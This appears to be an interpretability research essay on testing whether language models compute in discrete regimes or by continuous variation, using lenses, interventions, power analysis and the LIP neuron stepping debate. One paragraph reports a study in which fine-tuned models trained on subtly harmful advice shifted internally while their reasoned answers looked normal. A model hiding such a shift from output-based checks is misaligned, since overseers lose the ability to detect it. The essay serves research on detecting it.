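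In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but it was the best at finding the intermediate concepts the model needed for an answer. Poor next-token prediction is therefore not necessarily a fault in this lens. GPT-2 is also one of the models on which the logit lens works well. The replication didn't test for intermediate concepts, so it doesn't show whether the Jacobian lens is useful for finding them in GPT-2.

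The replication is more useful as a warning about how to fit and score a lens. Excluding the first 32 positions of each sequence from the average improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank for the right token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. If one supposed regime occurred mainly near the start of texts, its lens could differ from the others just because it included more of those early positions. In a chain of reasoning, for example, the setup and the final answer differ in position as well as purpose.

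Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ also produced a misleading success. The Jacobian lens then beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers, but it gave only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces. A lens can score well by predicting common tokens, which are often right, without revealing much about the activation.

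### Fitting one lens for each regime

There appears to be no published test of Jacobian lenses fitted separately for each regime, though the lens dates only from 2026 and such a test may exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability, has a section on each of the three lenses, but no section title refers to fitting lenses separately for different contexts. The closest evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers restricted which texts and positions they averaged over, for example by leaving out positions where the next token was punctuation, and found no meaningful improvement. But they apparently judged these lenses on general benchmarks, so the results don't show whether each lens would have worked better on its own kind of text.

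The test would begin with a rule that assigns contexts to regimes. The rule could come from an SLDS or from merged regions of activation space, but it shouldn't use the lens or the Jacobians. If researchers clustered the Jacobians and then found that the clusters had different Jacobians, the result would be circular. They should also fix the rule before they fit any lenses.

Next, they would split the documents into a fitting set and a scoring set, keeping each document whole because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. They would then fit one lens per regime, using the same number of documents and the same range of positions for each. Fitting a lens takes little text. On the benchmarks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a Jacobian lens fitted on only ten sequences of 128 tokens beat the other two lenses.

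To score the lenses, researchers would add a small vector $v_c$ to the activation in each new context $c$ and measure the change $\Delta_c$ in the final layer, averaged over the same later positions as the lens. The error is

$$E = \frac{\sum_c \lVert \Delta_c - J_{r(c)}\,v_c \rVert^2}{\sum_c \lVert \Delta_c \rVert^2}$$

where $r(c)$ is the regime that the rule assigns to the context. An error of 0 means that the lenses predict every response perfectly, and an error of 1 means that they do no better than predicting no change. This tests what a Jacobian is supposed to describe, whereas next-token accuracy mostly rewards something else. The small vectors could be scaled-down differences between real activations, so that the test concentrates on changes the model might actually encounter.

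A lower error than that of a single lens would not mean much by itself. Each of the following comparisons addresses a different explanation.

| Comparison | Explanation it would rule out if the regime lenses did better |
|---|---|
| One lens for all contexts | The model responds in the same way everywhere |
| Random groups of the same sizes | Any division into groups would have helped |
| Groups by topic, token type or position | The regimes only repeat obvious properties of the text |
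| One lens that varies smoothly | The response changes gradually between contexts |

Lenses fitted to random groups should do slightly worse on new documents than the single lens, because each is fitted to less data and the members of a random group share nothing distinctive for it to learn. If they do better, the fitting and scoring data probably weren't properly separated.

Even if topic groups do as well as the supposed regimes, the regimes may still be real, since a model could process arithmetic one way and prose another. To separate the effect of regime from that of topic, researchers could take many problems on one topic, such as bakeries, and check whether the regime labels still improve the predictions.

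### The comparison with a smooth lens

Separate lenses can do better in all the other comparisons even if the Jacobian changes gradually, so a fair test would compare them with a lens that can also change gradually.

For two regimes, researchers could define a coordinate $s$ that runs from −1 at the centre of one to 1 at the centre of the other, and fit

$$J(s) = J_0 + g(s)\,J_1$$

Setting $g(s)$ to −1 for negative $s$ and 1 for positive $s$ gives two separate lenses with a sudden switch between them, while setting $g(s) = s$ gives one lens that changes steadily with $s$. Both versions have two matrices to fit and use the same coordinate, so neither is more flexible than the other.

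The next table shows the error each would have on a single slope that varies from context to context, as a percentage of the spread that a single fixed lens would leave. In the clustered cases, half the contexts have slopes around −1 and half around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each cluster.

| Position of the contexts | True change in the slope | Error of separate lenses | Error of smooth lens |
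|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | Sudden | 0% | 25% |
| Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | Gradual | 25% | 0% |
| Clustered near −1 and 1 | Sudden | 0% | 1% |
| Clustered near −1 and 1 | Gradual | 1% | 0% |

The test clearly distinguishes the two hypotheses when contexts are evenly spread, but it nearly fails when they are clustered, because the two lenses make almost the same predictions at the ends and hardly any contexts fall in the middle. Ordinary text may well be clustered this way, so researchers would need to write texts that change step by step, for instance from a word problem to a bare sum, and check that the activations take intermediate values.

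Even when separate lenses win, the smooth lens may have lost because the true change is gradual but not in a straight line. A more flexible version would fit the steepness as well:

$$g(s) = \frac{\tanh(ks)}{\tanh(k)}$$

At $k = 20$, for example, about three quarters of the change happens within 5% of the distance between the two centres. The fitted $k$ would be more informative than a verdict for one lens or the other because it would show how abrupt the change is. As in an interpolation test, researchers should fix the scale of $s$ in advance.

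Models with more than two regimes need more than one coordinate. Here the probabilities from Shafran and colleagues' method could help, because they can also serve as weights for a blend:

$$J(x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, J_k$$

Rounding the largest probability to 1 and the rest to 0 turns the blend into separate lenses. If most probabilities are already close to 0 or 1, the blended and separate versions will again be hard to tell apart. This can happen even when the activations don't form separate groups, because small differences along many dimensions can add up to a probability near 1 for one region. A second smooth lens, based on distances along a few chosen directions, would guard against mistaking this effect for separate groups.

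### Swapping directions between regimes

A lens also supplies directions for interventions, which adds a causal test. For a token $q$ with unembedding vector $w_q$, the lens for regime $r$ gives the direction

$$v_q^{(r)} = J_r^{\top} w_q$$

Researchers have already used such directions from a single lens to exchange one concept for another. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby". They measured how much of each was in the activation and swapped the amounts:

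$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the two amounts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. The model then answered "Rugby". Over many such trials, the new concept reached the model's top five answers 88% of the time. When the researchers instead swapped the part of each concept's representation that a few lens directions couldn't express, this fell to 5%, although they matched the size of the changes. The outcome can therefore depend strongly on the choice of direction.

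To test two regimes, researchers would find concepts that occur in both, such as the number 36 in prose and in a sum. In each regime, they would make the swap once with that regime's directions and once with the other's, again matching the size of the change. If the regimes use different directions for the same concept, each lens should work better in its own regime. If only one does, that lens could be a better fit overall. Lenses from random groups and from different topics would again serve as controls.

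This would show that the difference between the lenses matters for the model's output, but not that the model changes abruptly from one set of directions to the other. To test for an abrupt change, researchers would need to repeat the swap on the texts that change step by step. If the prose directions lose their effect in proportion to how far the text has moved towards arithmetic, the model is using a gradually changing code. If they work equally well up to a point and then stop working, that would support a boundary. The change in the concept's score would be a better measure than the change in its rank, because rank always changes in jumps.

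Researchers could also look for the source of a difference between lenses by fitting each lens twice, once as usual and once with the attention weights frozen while calculating the Jacobians. If the difference appears only in the usual version, it comes from how small changes redirect attention. If it remains with attention frozen, it comes from how the model processes the information or from which positions it was already attending to.

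## Why does a failure to predict not settle the question?

In many tests for discrete regimes, researchers label each activation with a regime, give the label to a predictor, and check whether its predictions improve. If they don't measurably improve, the result is a predictive null. A predictive null doesn't establish that the computation varies continuously, because a model with perfectly sharp regimes can easily produce one.

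### Three things a label could predict

A regime label might help predict the next token, the next activation, or the label a person would give the text. If it fails to help with one of these, that is only weak evidence about whether it helps with the other two.

Suppose a model sometimes recalls the answer to 36 + 59 and sometimes works it out. The next token is "95" either way, so knowing the regime doesn't help to predict it. A reader would call the text "calculation" in both cases, so the regime doesn't match the reader's labels either. But the two methods could produce different activations, and then the regime would help to predict the next activation. Gupta and Kumar's null result concerned labels for phases of reasoning, so it doesn't rule out regimes of this kind.

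A model's outputs may not reveal a clear change in its activations. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned several copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The larger the harmful share, the further the copies' activations moved along directions associated with undesirable traits. But when the copies reasoned before answering, their answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the answers also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. These differences are between fine-tuned copies rather than between regimes within one model.

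### Why a good predictor gains nothing

Let $H$ be an activation, $Z$ a regime label computed from it, and $Y$ any target. Anyone who knows $H$ can work out $Z$, so the label adds nothing:

$$P(Y \mid H, Z) = P(Y \mid H) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(Y; Z \mid H) = 0$$

The quantity on the right is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ once $H$ is known. It is zero for every target, however sharp the regimes are, so the label cannot improve an ideal predictor that already uses $H$.

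Real predictors are not ideal, and any gain comes from their shortcomings. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive the error in estimates of this kind. Since the true gain here is zero, the measured gain on a large test set is just the difference between two errors:

$$\text{measured gain} = \varepsilon_H - \varepsilon_{HZ}$$

where $\varepsilon_H$ is how far the predictor falls short of the ideal without the label, and $\varepsilon_{HZ}$ is how far it falls short with the label. The gain is positive if the label supplies something that the predictor failed to compute for itself. It can also be negative, for instance if the extra input makes the predictor overfit.

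Pimentel and colleagues' results show how much these errors can matter. They estimated how much information the activations of BERT, an early language model, contain about each word's part of speech. In theory, the activations contain at least as much as the word alone, because they identify the word and reflect its context. But the estimate for BERT was higher than for a control based on the word alone in only five of the 11 languages they tested.

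A small example shows how the result depends on the choice of predictor. Let $h$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and label each value by its sign. One target has two regimes, with a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it. The other target has no regimes and is the smooth curve used earlier to test switching models. The table gives the share of variance that each predictor explains.

| Predictor | Two regimes, $y = \lvert h \rvert$ | No regimes, $y = h^2$ |
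|---|---|---|
| One line, without the label | 0% | 0% |
| One line, with the label as an extra input | 0% | 0% |
| A separate line for each label | 100% | 94% |
| A flexible curve, without the label | 100% | 100% |
| A flexible curve, with the label | 100% | 100% |

The label does not improve the flexible curve even when the regimes are real, but it greatly improves the separate lines even when there are no regimes. Neither result therefore distinguishes the two columns very well.

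The second row shows a less obvious way to miss a regime. A label used only as an extra input to a linear predictor can move the line up or down but can't change its slope, and these regimes differ in slope. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that compares a probe on a baseline with a probe on the baseline plus another representation, which is a natural way to test whether regime labels add information beyond the activations. But the probes in its experiments were linear classifiers, which would miss a regime that differs only in slope.

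*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as the amount of information that a given class of predictors can extract. For linear predictors, it corresponds to $R^2$. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a reader who can't break the code can use only the original. Similarly, a regime label adds no information to the activation, but it may put the information already there into a form that a simple predictor can use. Any gain from adding the label therefore depends as much on the class of predictors as on the transformer.

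This argument assumes that the label comes only from the predictor's input activation. But a switching model may infer labels from the whole chain, including later sentences, or the predictor may receive a compressed activation while the label comes from the full one. Such a label could improve even an ideal predictor. That would show only that the extra information is useful, and a running average of earlier activations might be just as useful without any regimes.

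### Other ways to miss real regimes

The analysis may use the wrong layer or tokens. Regimes at layer 24 may not be visible at layer 16. Sampling only the last token will miss a regime that covers only the first three tokens of each sentence.

Assuming the wrong number of regimes can also hide them. Suppose a model has three equally common regimes, with slopes of 1, −1 and 0 and similar inputs in each. If the analyst allows only two labels and the fit merges the first two regimes, their average slope is 0, the same as in the third. The labels then predict nothing, even though the regimes are very different.

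Compression can discard all of the signal. Pimentel and colleagues note that no function of an activation can contain more information about a target than the activation itself, and it may contain much less. Suppose activations form two tight clusters at −1 and 1 along one direction, so the variance in that direction is about 1. If 40 other directions each have a variance of 4, PCA with 40 components will keep those and drop the only direction that separates the clusters.

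Sometimes there is little for any method to find. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from all of it. The gap between them is the headroom, and the useful measure is how much of it the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

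Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer had to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study. A probe read the total precision of the studies from the activations. When Garg changed the data so that measurement error mattered more, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The drop came from the data rather than from a worse representation, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

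A regime can leave little headroom for the same reason. In the hardest of X's toy data sources, knowing the hidden state would barely have improved predictions. A test of whether $Z$ adds to $H$ has no headroom at all if the label comes from $H$, because the best prediction from $H$ alone is then also the best prediction from $H$ and $Z$ together.

### How many tokens a test needs

Even with a suitable predictor, a test may be too small to detect a regime that matters only occasionally. For example, if knowing the regime improves the prediction by a substantial 0.2 nats on 1% of tokens and not at all on the rest, the average gain is only 0.002 nats.

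The best way to look for it is to score both predictors on the same tokens and analyse the difference on each one. Suppose these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the test needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.3}{0.002}\right)^2 \approx 176{,}000$$

independent tokens, where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With 10,000 tokens, the test would detect the gain only about 10% of the time. The usual outcome would be a null, even though the regime is real and has a large effect where it occurs.

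Pairing the scores greatly reduces the number of tokens needed. If each predictor's loss had a standard deviation of 3 nats across tokens, comparing averages from two separate samples would require about 35 million tokens in each.

However, tokens from the same document are not independent, so the test needs more of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading benchmark was about three times as large after accounting for questions that shared a passage. If correlation between tokens had the same effect, the test would need about 1.6 million tokens.

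Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, reviewed existing experiments in language research and concluded that many were too small to reliably detect the effects they were testing for.

Instead of collecting more data, researchers could say in advance which 1% of tokens the regime should affect and test only those. The average gain on those tokens would be 0.2 nats, and with the same standard deviation, roughly 20 independent tokens would be enough. Kaplan also used too broad an average in his preliminary run. His score over seven aspects of behaviour didn't change, although two of them had clearly shifted. He then wrote new questions for those two, so that he wasn't testing them on the data that had led him to choose them.

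### Why a successful prediction is also ambiguous

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem for decades. Answers to a questionnaire might be correlated because people fall into distinct types, as in a latent class model, or because they differ by degrees along one or more underlying traits, as in a factor model. Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, explain that a model with $K$ classes and a model with $K-1$ continuous factors can imply exactly the same covariances, a result they credit to Bartholomew.

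The case of two classes and one factor is easy to check. Let $\pi$ be the share of people in the first class, $d$ the vector of differences between the class averages, and $\Psi$ the variance of each answer within a class. For the factor model, let $\lambda$ be how strongly the trait affects each answer and $\Psi$ the remaining variance. The covariances are

$$\Sigma_{\text{classes}} = \pi(1-\pi)\,d d^{\top} + \Psi, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{factor}} = \lambda\lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

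They are equal if $\lambda = \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\,d$. For example, suppose two equally common classes differ by 2 points on every question, and answers within each class have a variance of 1. Each answer then has a total variance of 2, and any two answers have a covariance of 1. A single continuous trait with a variance of 1 gives the same figures if it raises every answer by the same amount and each answer also has noise of variance 1.

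PCA and linear regression use only the averages and covariances of activations. If two sets of activations share these, a linear rule for predicting some dimensions from the others will have the same $R^2$ in both, even if one set has two discrete groups and the other has none.

The full data contain more information than the covariances do. Lubke and Neale tested how well model selection can use this extra information. They simulated answers to ten questions, with about 200 people per class, and compared class models, factor models and mixtures of the two. BIC never chose the correct model when the data came from two classes 1.5 standard deviations apart, but it did so 97% of the time when the classes were 3 standard deviations apart.

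When the data came from one continuous trait, BIC chose the correct model 93% of the time. But if the researchers had considered only class models, they would have chosen three classes, the most they fitted to those data, although there were none. More data made this kind of mistake worse in another simulation, which had two true classes and a continuous trait within each. Again using only class models, the researchers would have chosen four classes with the largest sample. A study of language models that compares only different numbers of regimes runs the same risk, and it usually has far more data.

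The parallel is limited because the covariance result concerns separate observations, whereas a sequence of activations also shows how one state leads to the next. Also, two models that can match the same covariances may not both do so when fitted to real data. According to *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile* (2011), a two-class model fitted to data from a single continuous trait generally underestimates the covariances. Comparing a switching model's implied covariances with the observed ones could therefore reveal some false regimes.

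A good fit from a continuous model also doesn't prove that there are no groups. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes simulated answers to a ten-question survey from four unordered groups of respondents. A model with one continuous factor fitted the answers perfectly. Similarly, regimes may still be present in activations that a smooth model fits well.

### What an informative null needs

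A null result is informative if the same analysis would have detected regimes had they existed. The most direct check is a positive control, a test case with a known regime. Kaplan's study is a useful template. He first compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. He then used the fine-tuned copies, which differed from the original by known amounts, to find how small a shift his test could detect.

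To find the weakest regime that their analysis can detect, researchers could fit a smooth rule that predicts each real activation from the one before. They could then generate artificial sequences from that rule, replacing it with a different rule in some stretches, and vary how common these stretches are and how much the rules differ. The artificial data should go through every step of the real analysis, including compression. Training a transformer on text from a discrete source would be a poorer control, because the transformer may not develop discrete regimes.

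A positive control would also reveal the flaw in adding a label to a flexible predictor. The label would not improve the predictions even when researchers had planted a regime, so they would know that a null result on the real activations was uninformative.

Next, researchers need to state the smallest effect that would matter. Medical researchers often do this by asking patients. For lower back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a threshold of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. Regimes have no such obvious threshold, so researchers have to derive one from the hypothesis. If a regime should cover at least 1% of tokens and improve predictions on them by at least 0.2 nats, the smallest gain of interest is 0.002 nats, averaged over all tokens.

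They can then use an equivalence test to check whether they can rule out an effect that large. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a standard procedure with two one-sided tests, one against an effect above the upper limit and the other against an effect below the lower limit. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. Here are two hypothetical results with the same estimate and limits of ±0.002 nats:

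| Independent tokens | Estimated gain | 90% confidence interval | Can it rule out a gain of 0.002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | −0.0046 to 0.0052 | No |
| 176,000 | 0.0003 | −0.0009 to 0.0015 | Yes |

An ordinary significance test would show no significant gain in either case, but only the larger study provides evidence that any gain is too small to matter.

Finally, the null should hold across several encoders, layers, time units and numbers of regimes. Garg, for instance, used both linear and nonlinear probes at every layer. Trying many combinations makes a false discovery more likely, since 40 tests at the 5% level produce two on average by chance. It doesn't make a false null more likely if researchers require every combination to pass the equivalence test. They should also report the combination with the highest upper limit, because a regime could most easily go undetected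 there.

Such a null result would still apply only to regimes like the planted ones. It could show, for example, that a model has no regimes that cover at least 1% of sentences and change the next activation by more than a stated amount. This claim is much narrower than "reasoning is continuous", but the data can support it.

### Is the hypothesis unfalsifiable?

I think the vague version of the discrete regimes hypothesis is impossible to refute if a null result can always be explained another way. If someone claims only that a model has regimes of some kind, at some layer, with some effect, no number of null results will prove them wrong.

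Someone might claim that Llama-3.1-8B has between three and six regimes at layer 16, that each covers at least 5% of sentences, and that the model's response to small changes differs by at least half between them. If a well-controlled study finds no such regimes, that specific claim is wrong. Its defenders could reply that the regimes are rarer or weaker than they thought, but regimes that cover only 0.1% of sentences don't describe how the model usually works. Regimes that have no effect on later activations, outputs or responses to small changes don't count as modes, because modes must differ in how they turn inputs into outputs.

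Researchers can also intervene instead of relying on prediction alone. In *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* (Romeijn and Williamson, 2018), the main example is a model in which hidden depression explains why fear and loathing occur together. The model has five unknown probabilities, but the data provide only three independent frequencies, so infinitely many sets of values fit equally well. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between them, but an intervention can, because values that fit the same observations may predict different results when an experimenter changes something.

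This works only if researchers already know enough about how the system responds to the intervention. That condition is hard to meet in psychology but much easier to meet with transformers, because experimenters know all the weights, can set an activation to any value, and can rerun the model on the same text. The main difficulty is that an artificial activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

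The objection applies equally to the rival hypothesis. Someone who believes that computation varies continuously could explain any jump as a very steep slope, so they also need to say in advance how steep a change they would count as continuous.

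## Which experiments would tell discrete regimes from continuous variation?

Neuroscientists have argued for about a decade over a similar question about single neurons. Both sides had good data and careful statistics, but the conclusion changed when researchers improved the continuous model.

### Steps or ramps in the monkey brain

The neurons are in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey cortex that helps plan eye movements. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction by looking towards one of two targets. Averaged over many trials, a neuron's firing rate often gradually rises before one choice and falls before the other. Most researchers took this ramp to mean that the neuron tracks the evidence as it accumulates.

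Averaging across trials can turn steps into a ramp. Suppose a neuron jumps instantly from 20 to 40 spikes per second, and the jump is equally likely at any moment within half a second. The average then rises in a straight line, though no single trial contains a ramp. The spread across trials distinguishes steps from ramps better. Halfway through, this neuron is at 20 on half the trials and at 40 on the rest, whereas a neuron that ramped identically every time would always be at 30. The difference is harder to detect in practice because real ramps would be noisy too, and researchers have to infer the firing rate from only about 15 spikes in that half-second.

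In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted two models to individual trials from 40 LIP neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts noisily up or down and stays fixed if it reaches an upper limit. In the stepping model, the rate jumps at most once, at a random time, to a high or low value. Both models reproduced the average responses acceptably, but the stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better.

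Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, objected that steps could happen at any time in the stepping model, while every ramp in the ramping model had to begin at the same point in the trial. The monkey may have used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of a 500- to 1,000-millisecond display, so the ramps could have begun at different times too. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment*, replied that they had claimed only that stepping described most of the neurons better than this type of ramping did.

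Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a more specific flaw. The ramping model had no lower limit, so when the evidence favoured the other target, the rate kept sinking towards zero. The real neurons levelled off at around 10 spikes per second, so their late spikes counted heavily against the model. Zylberberg and Shadlen simulated ramping neurons with a constant 10 spikes per second added. The original comparison strongly favoured steps, although none of these neurons stepped. Latimer and colleagues had tested their method on simulated ramps, but they had generated these with the flawed model, so the simulations had almost no late spikes and didn't reveal the problem.

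*No cause for pause* (Latimer, Huk and Pillow, 2017) compared the stepping model with a ramping model that could level off above zero, and each described about half of the neurons better. Changing the ramping model had switched the better fit from stepping to ramping for roughly a quarter of the neurons. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski et al., 2019) also found a roughly even split with an improved ramping model. For many neurons, the fitted ramps were so noisy that it was no longer clear how they differed from steps.

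In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and found that their combined activity drifted and wandered on single trials, as the ramping account predicts. Individual neurons might still step, since their combined activity can ramp if they step at different times.

Researchers who study transformers can read activations directly, so they can check individual texts before averaging. But choosing a fair continuous model is just as hard for them. A single linear rule is too weak an alternative to test a switching model against, much like a ramp with no lower limit. Chandrasekaran, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2018), in *Brittleness in model selection analysis of single neuron firing rates*, found that even a small mismatch between the simulated data and a model's assumptions could lead the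 comparison to favor the wrong theory. Researchers who expect continuous variation should therefore choose the continuous model themselves, and everyone should check that simulated data share the features of real activations that could mislead the comparison.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows what we should expect from six tests. "Graded texts" change step by step from one kind of text to another.

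| Test | Few discrete regimes | Continuous variation | Many overlapping features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of states between clusters | Few states in between, even on graded texts | Graded texts fill the gap | Any gaps are in different places for different features |
| Dwell times after controlling for the text | Long runs that barely change if the border moves | Run lengths depend on where the border is | Each feature has its own run length |
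| Interpolation between activations | Little change, then one jump at the border | Steady change | Jumps at various points, just as large within a supposed regime |
| Swaps over equal distances | Larger effect across regimes than within them | Similar effect across and within | Effect depends on which features change |
| Lenses | Separate lenses predict best | A smoothly varying lens predicts best | A lens with a term for each active feature predicts best |
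| Ablation of components used in only one regime | Harm stops abruptly at the border | Harm fades gradually | Harm follows particular features into any regime |

Dwell times help tell discrete regimes from continuous variation only if researchers also move the border. For the drifting Gaussian quantity described earlier, with a correlation of 0.9 between steps, runs above the border last about seven steps when the border is at the quantity's average. Raising the border by one standard deviation shortens them to fewer than four. If the quantity instead jumped between two tight clusters, moving the border within the gap between them would not change the run lengths.

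The text can create persistence, and it can also make fitted rules differ. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) describes a method that fits a separate linear map to each topic's changes from layer to layer. Two topics could get different maps even if the model applies the same curved function to both, because the function's slope varies with the input.

Researchers can subtract whatever topic, token type and position predict, but such a correction can remove too much or too little. *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain*, an unreviewed preprint, tests corrections meant to separate decision signals in the brain from signals caused by movement. It applies each correction to artificial data with no signal, with a signal unrelated to movement, and with a signal due only to movement. A valid correction should leave no signal in the first case,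 keep the signal in the second and remove it in the third. One flexible correction removed about half of the genuine signal. In real data, between 66 and 193 of 301 neurons still seemed to carry a decision signal, depending on the correction. The same three checks would work for transformers, with properties of the text in place of movement.

The last column of the table is the hardest to tell from the first, because a single feature can also switch on abruptly. The main difference is whether many things change together. Suppose researchers turn a word problem into a sum in ten small edits, and note which edit most changes each of several outputs, such as the scores for digits, units and connecting words. Under a global regime, the largest changes should come at the same edit. Two unrelated features, each equally likely to switch at any of the ten edits, would switch at the same one only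 10% of the time.

The corresponding lens would be

$$J(x) = J_0 + \sum_i a_i(x)\,J_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $J_i$ is its effect on the model's response. Researchers couldn't fit a full matrix for each of thousands of features, but they could use simple matrices for the features that vary most in the test texts.

Ablation is more useful as evidence for regimes than against them, since a model can follow two rules with the same components.

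### One full experiment

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would be a good model to test because its weights are public and two studies have already reached opposite conclusions about it. The test could use 2,000 ordinary chains of reasoning and 200 series of graded texts, each with ten small edits.

Researchers would first divide the problems in half, keeping all versions of a problem together. They would use the first half to make every choice that involves judgement, including the layer, the number of regimes, the rule that assigns activations to regimes, the scale of distance, the lenses and the components to ablate. They would then freeze these choices. The assignment rule should use only the text up to the current token, so that later text can't reveal the answer.

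Supporters of each hypothesis would register numerical predictions before looking at the second half of the data. Supporters of discrete regimes might predict that swaps across the border have at least twice the effect of equally long swaps within a regime, and that at least 70% of graded series change mostly at a single edit. Supporters of the other two hypotheses would set their own figures and choose their own models. Everyone would also agree on the smallest effect that matters and how many texts are needed to detect it.

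The positive control is a planted switch. Training a transformer on data that switch abruptly wouldn't reliably provide one, as the results of Dudley and colleagues suggest. It is safer to insert the switch into the network itself, just after the chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \beta\,\text{sigmoid}\big(k(w^\top h - c)\big)\,M h$$

The vector $w$ is a direction along which activations change slowly from token to token, scaled so that $w^\top h$ has a standard deviation of 1. The border is at $c$, where the unmodified model shows no jump. $M$ is a fixed random matrix, scaled so that $Mh$ is about as long as $h$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula leaves activations almost unchanged on one side of the border, and on the other side it adds a vector about a tenth as long as the activation. On that side, later layers respond to a small change $v$ roughly as they would normally respond to $v + \beta Mv$,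 so the slopes on the two sides differ by a known amount.

The constant $k$ sets how abrupt the change is. At $k = 100$, the sigmoid goes from 1% to 99% within a tenth of a standard deviation. At $k = 1$, this takes about nine standard deviations, so most activations fall in the middle of the transition. The same formula therefore provides both a switch and a gradual change, and the tests should detect the switch but not the gradual change. Researchers can also reduce $\beta$ until the tests miss the switch, to learn the weakest regime the tests could have detected. The density test has to use activations from after the inserted step, since the step doesn't change earlier ones.

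Two more negative controls would help. An untrained copy of the network would show how much apparent structure comes from the text and the architecture. Artificial sequences generated by the best continuous model would show how often the clustering and dwell-time tests find regimes that don't exist. These sequences need to match the real activations in more than averages and correlations. For example, if real activations bunch at the two ends of a scale, the artificial ones should too.

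Finally, researchers would run all six tests on the second half. For the interventions, they would record the result for each text separately, not just the average.

### Which results would count

The results would strongly support discrete regimes if most graded texts showed a jump at the registered border, many outputs changed at the same edit, and swaps across the border had more effect than equally long swaps within a regime. Separate lenses would also have to outperform both the smooth lens and the feature lens. None of these results should appear in the untrained network or the gradual control.

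Finding no jump would support continuous variation only if the tests also detected the planted switch and ruled out a natural one of the smallest size that matters. A smooth lens with only a few coordinates should also predict the responses to small changes about as well as any other lens. If the lens needed hundreds of coordinates, that would suggest many features instead.

The evidence would strongly favor many overlapping features if jumps were common but different outputs jumped at different edits, and if jumps within the supposed regimes were as large as jumps between them. In that case, the feature lens should predict best, and the number of regimes researchers find should keep rising as they add data.

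Several results would leave the question undecided. If the tests missed the planted switch or classified the gradual control as a switch, their results on the real model would be weak evidence. The lens comparison would also be weak evidence if graded texts didn't produce intermediate activations. If we found clusters and long runs but the interventions had no matching effect, that would show only that the activations carry persistent information about the text. If the jump disappeared under another reasonable scale of distance, I wouldn't count it for either side.

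### Why agreement between tests matters

Suppose a test finds discrete regimes 80% of the time when they exist and 30% of the time when they don't. If we start with even odds, one positive result raises the probability of regimes to about 73%. Three positive results raise it to 95%, but only if the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If all three compare the regimes with the same poor continuous model, the second and third add almost no evidence.

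In the LIP dispute, Latimer and colleagues repeated their comparison on 16 neurons from another laboratory, using the same ramping model, and it again favoured steps for 12 of them. When Zylberberg and Shadlen removed enough spikes to bring the low firing rates closer to zero, the number of neurons for which the comparison favoured ramps doubled from four to eight. A larger sample would have made the original result look stronger without fixing the flaw in the ramping model.

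In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a model comparison classified about half of the single trials as steps and half as ramps, but three other lines of evidence all favoured slow ramps.

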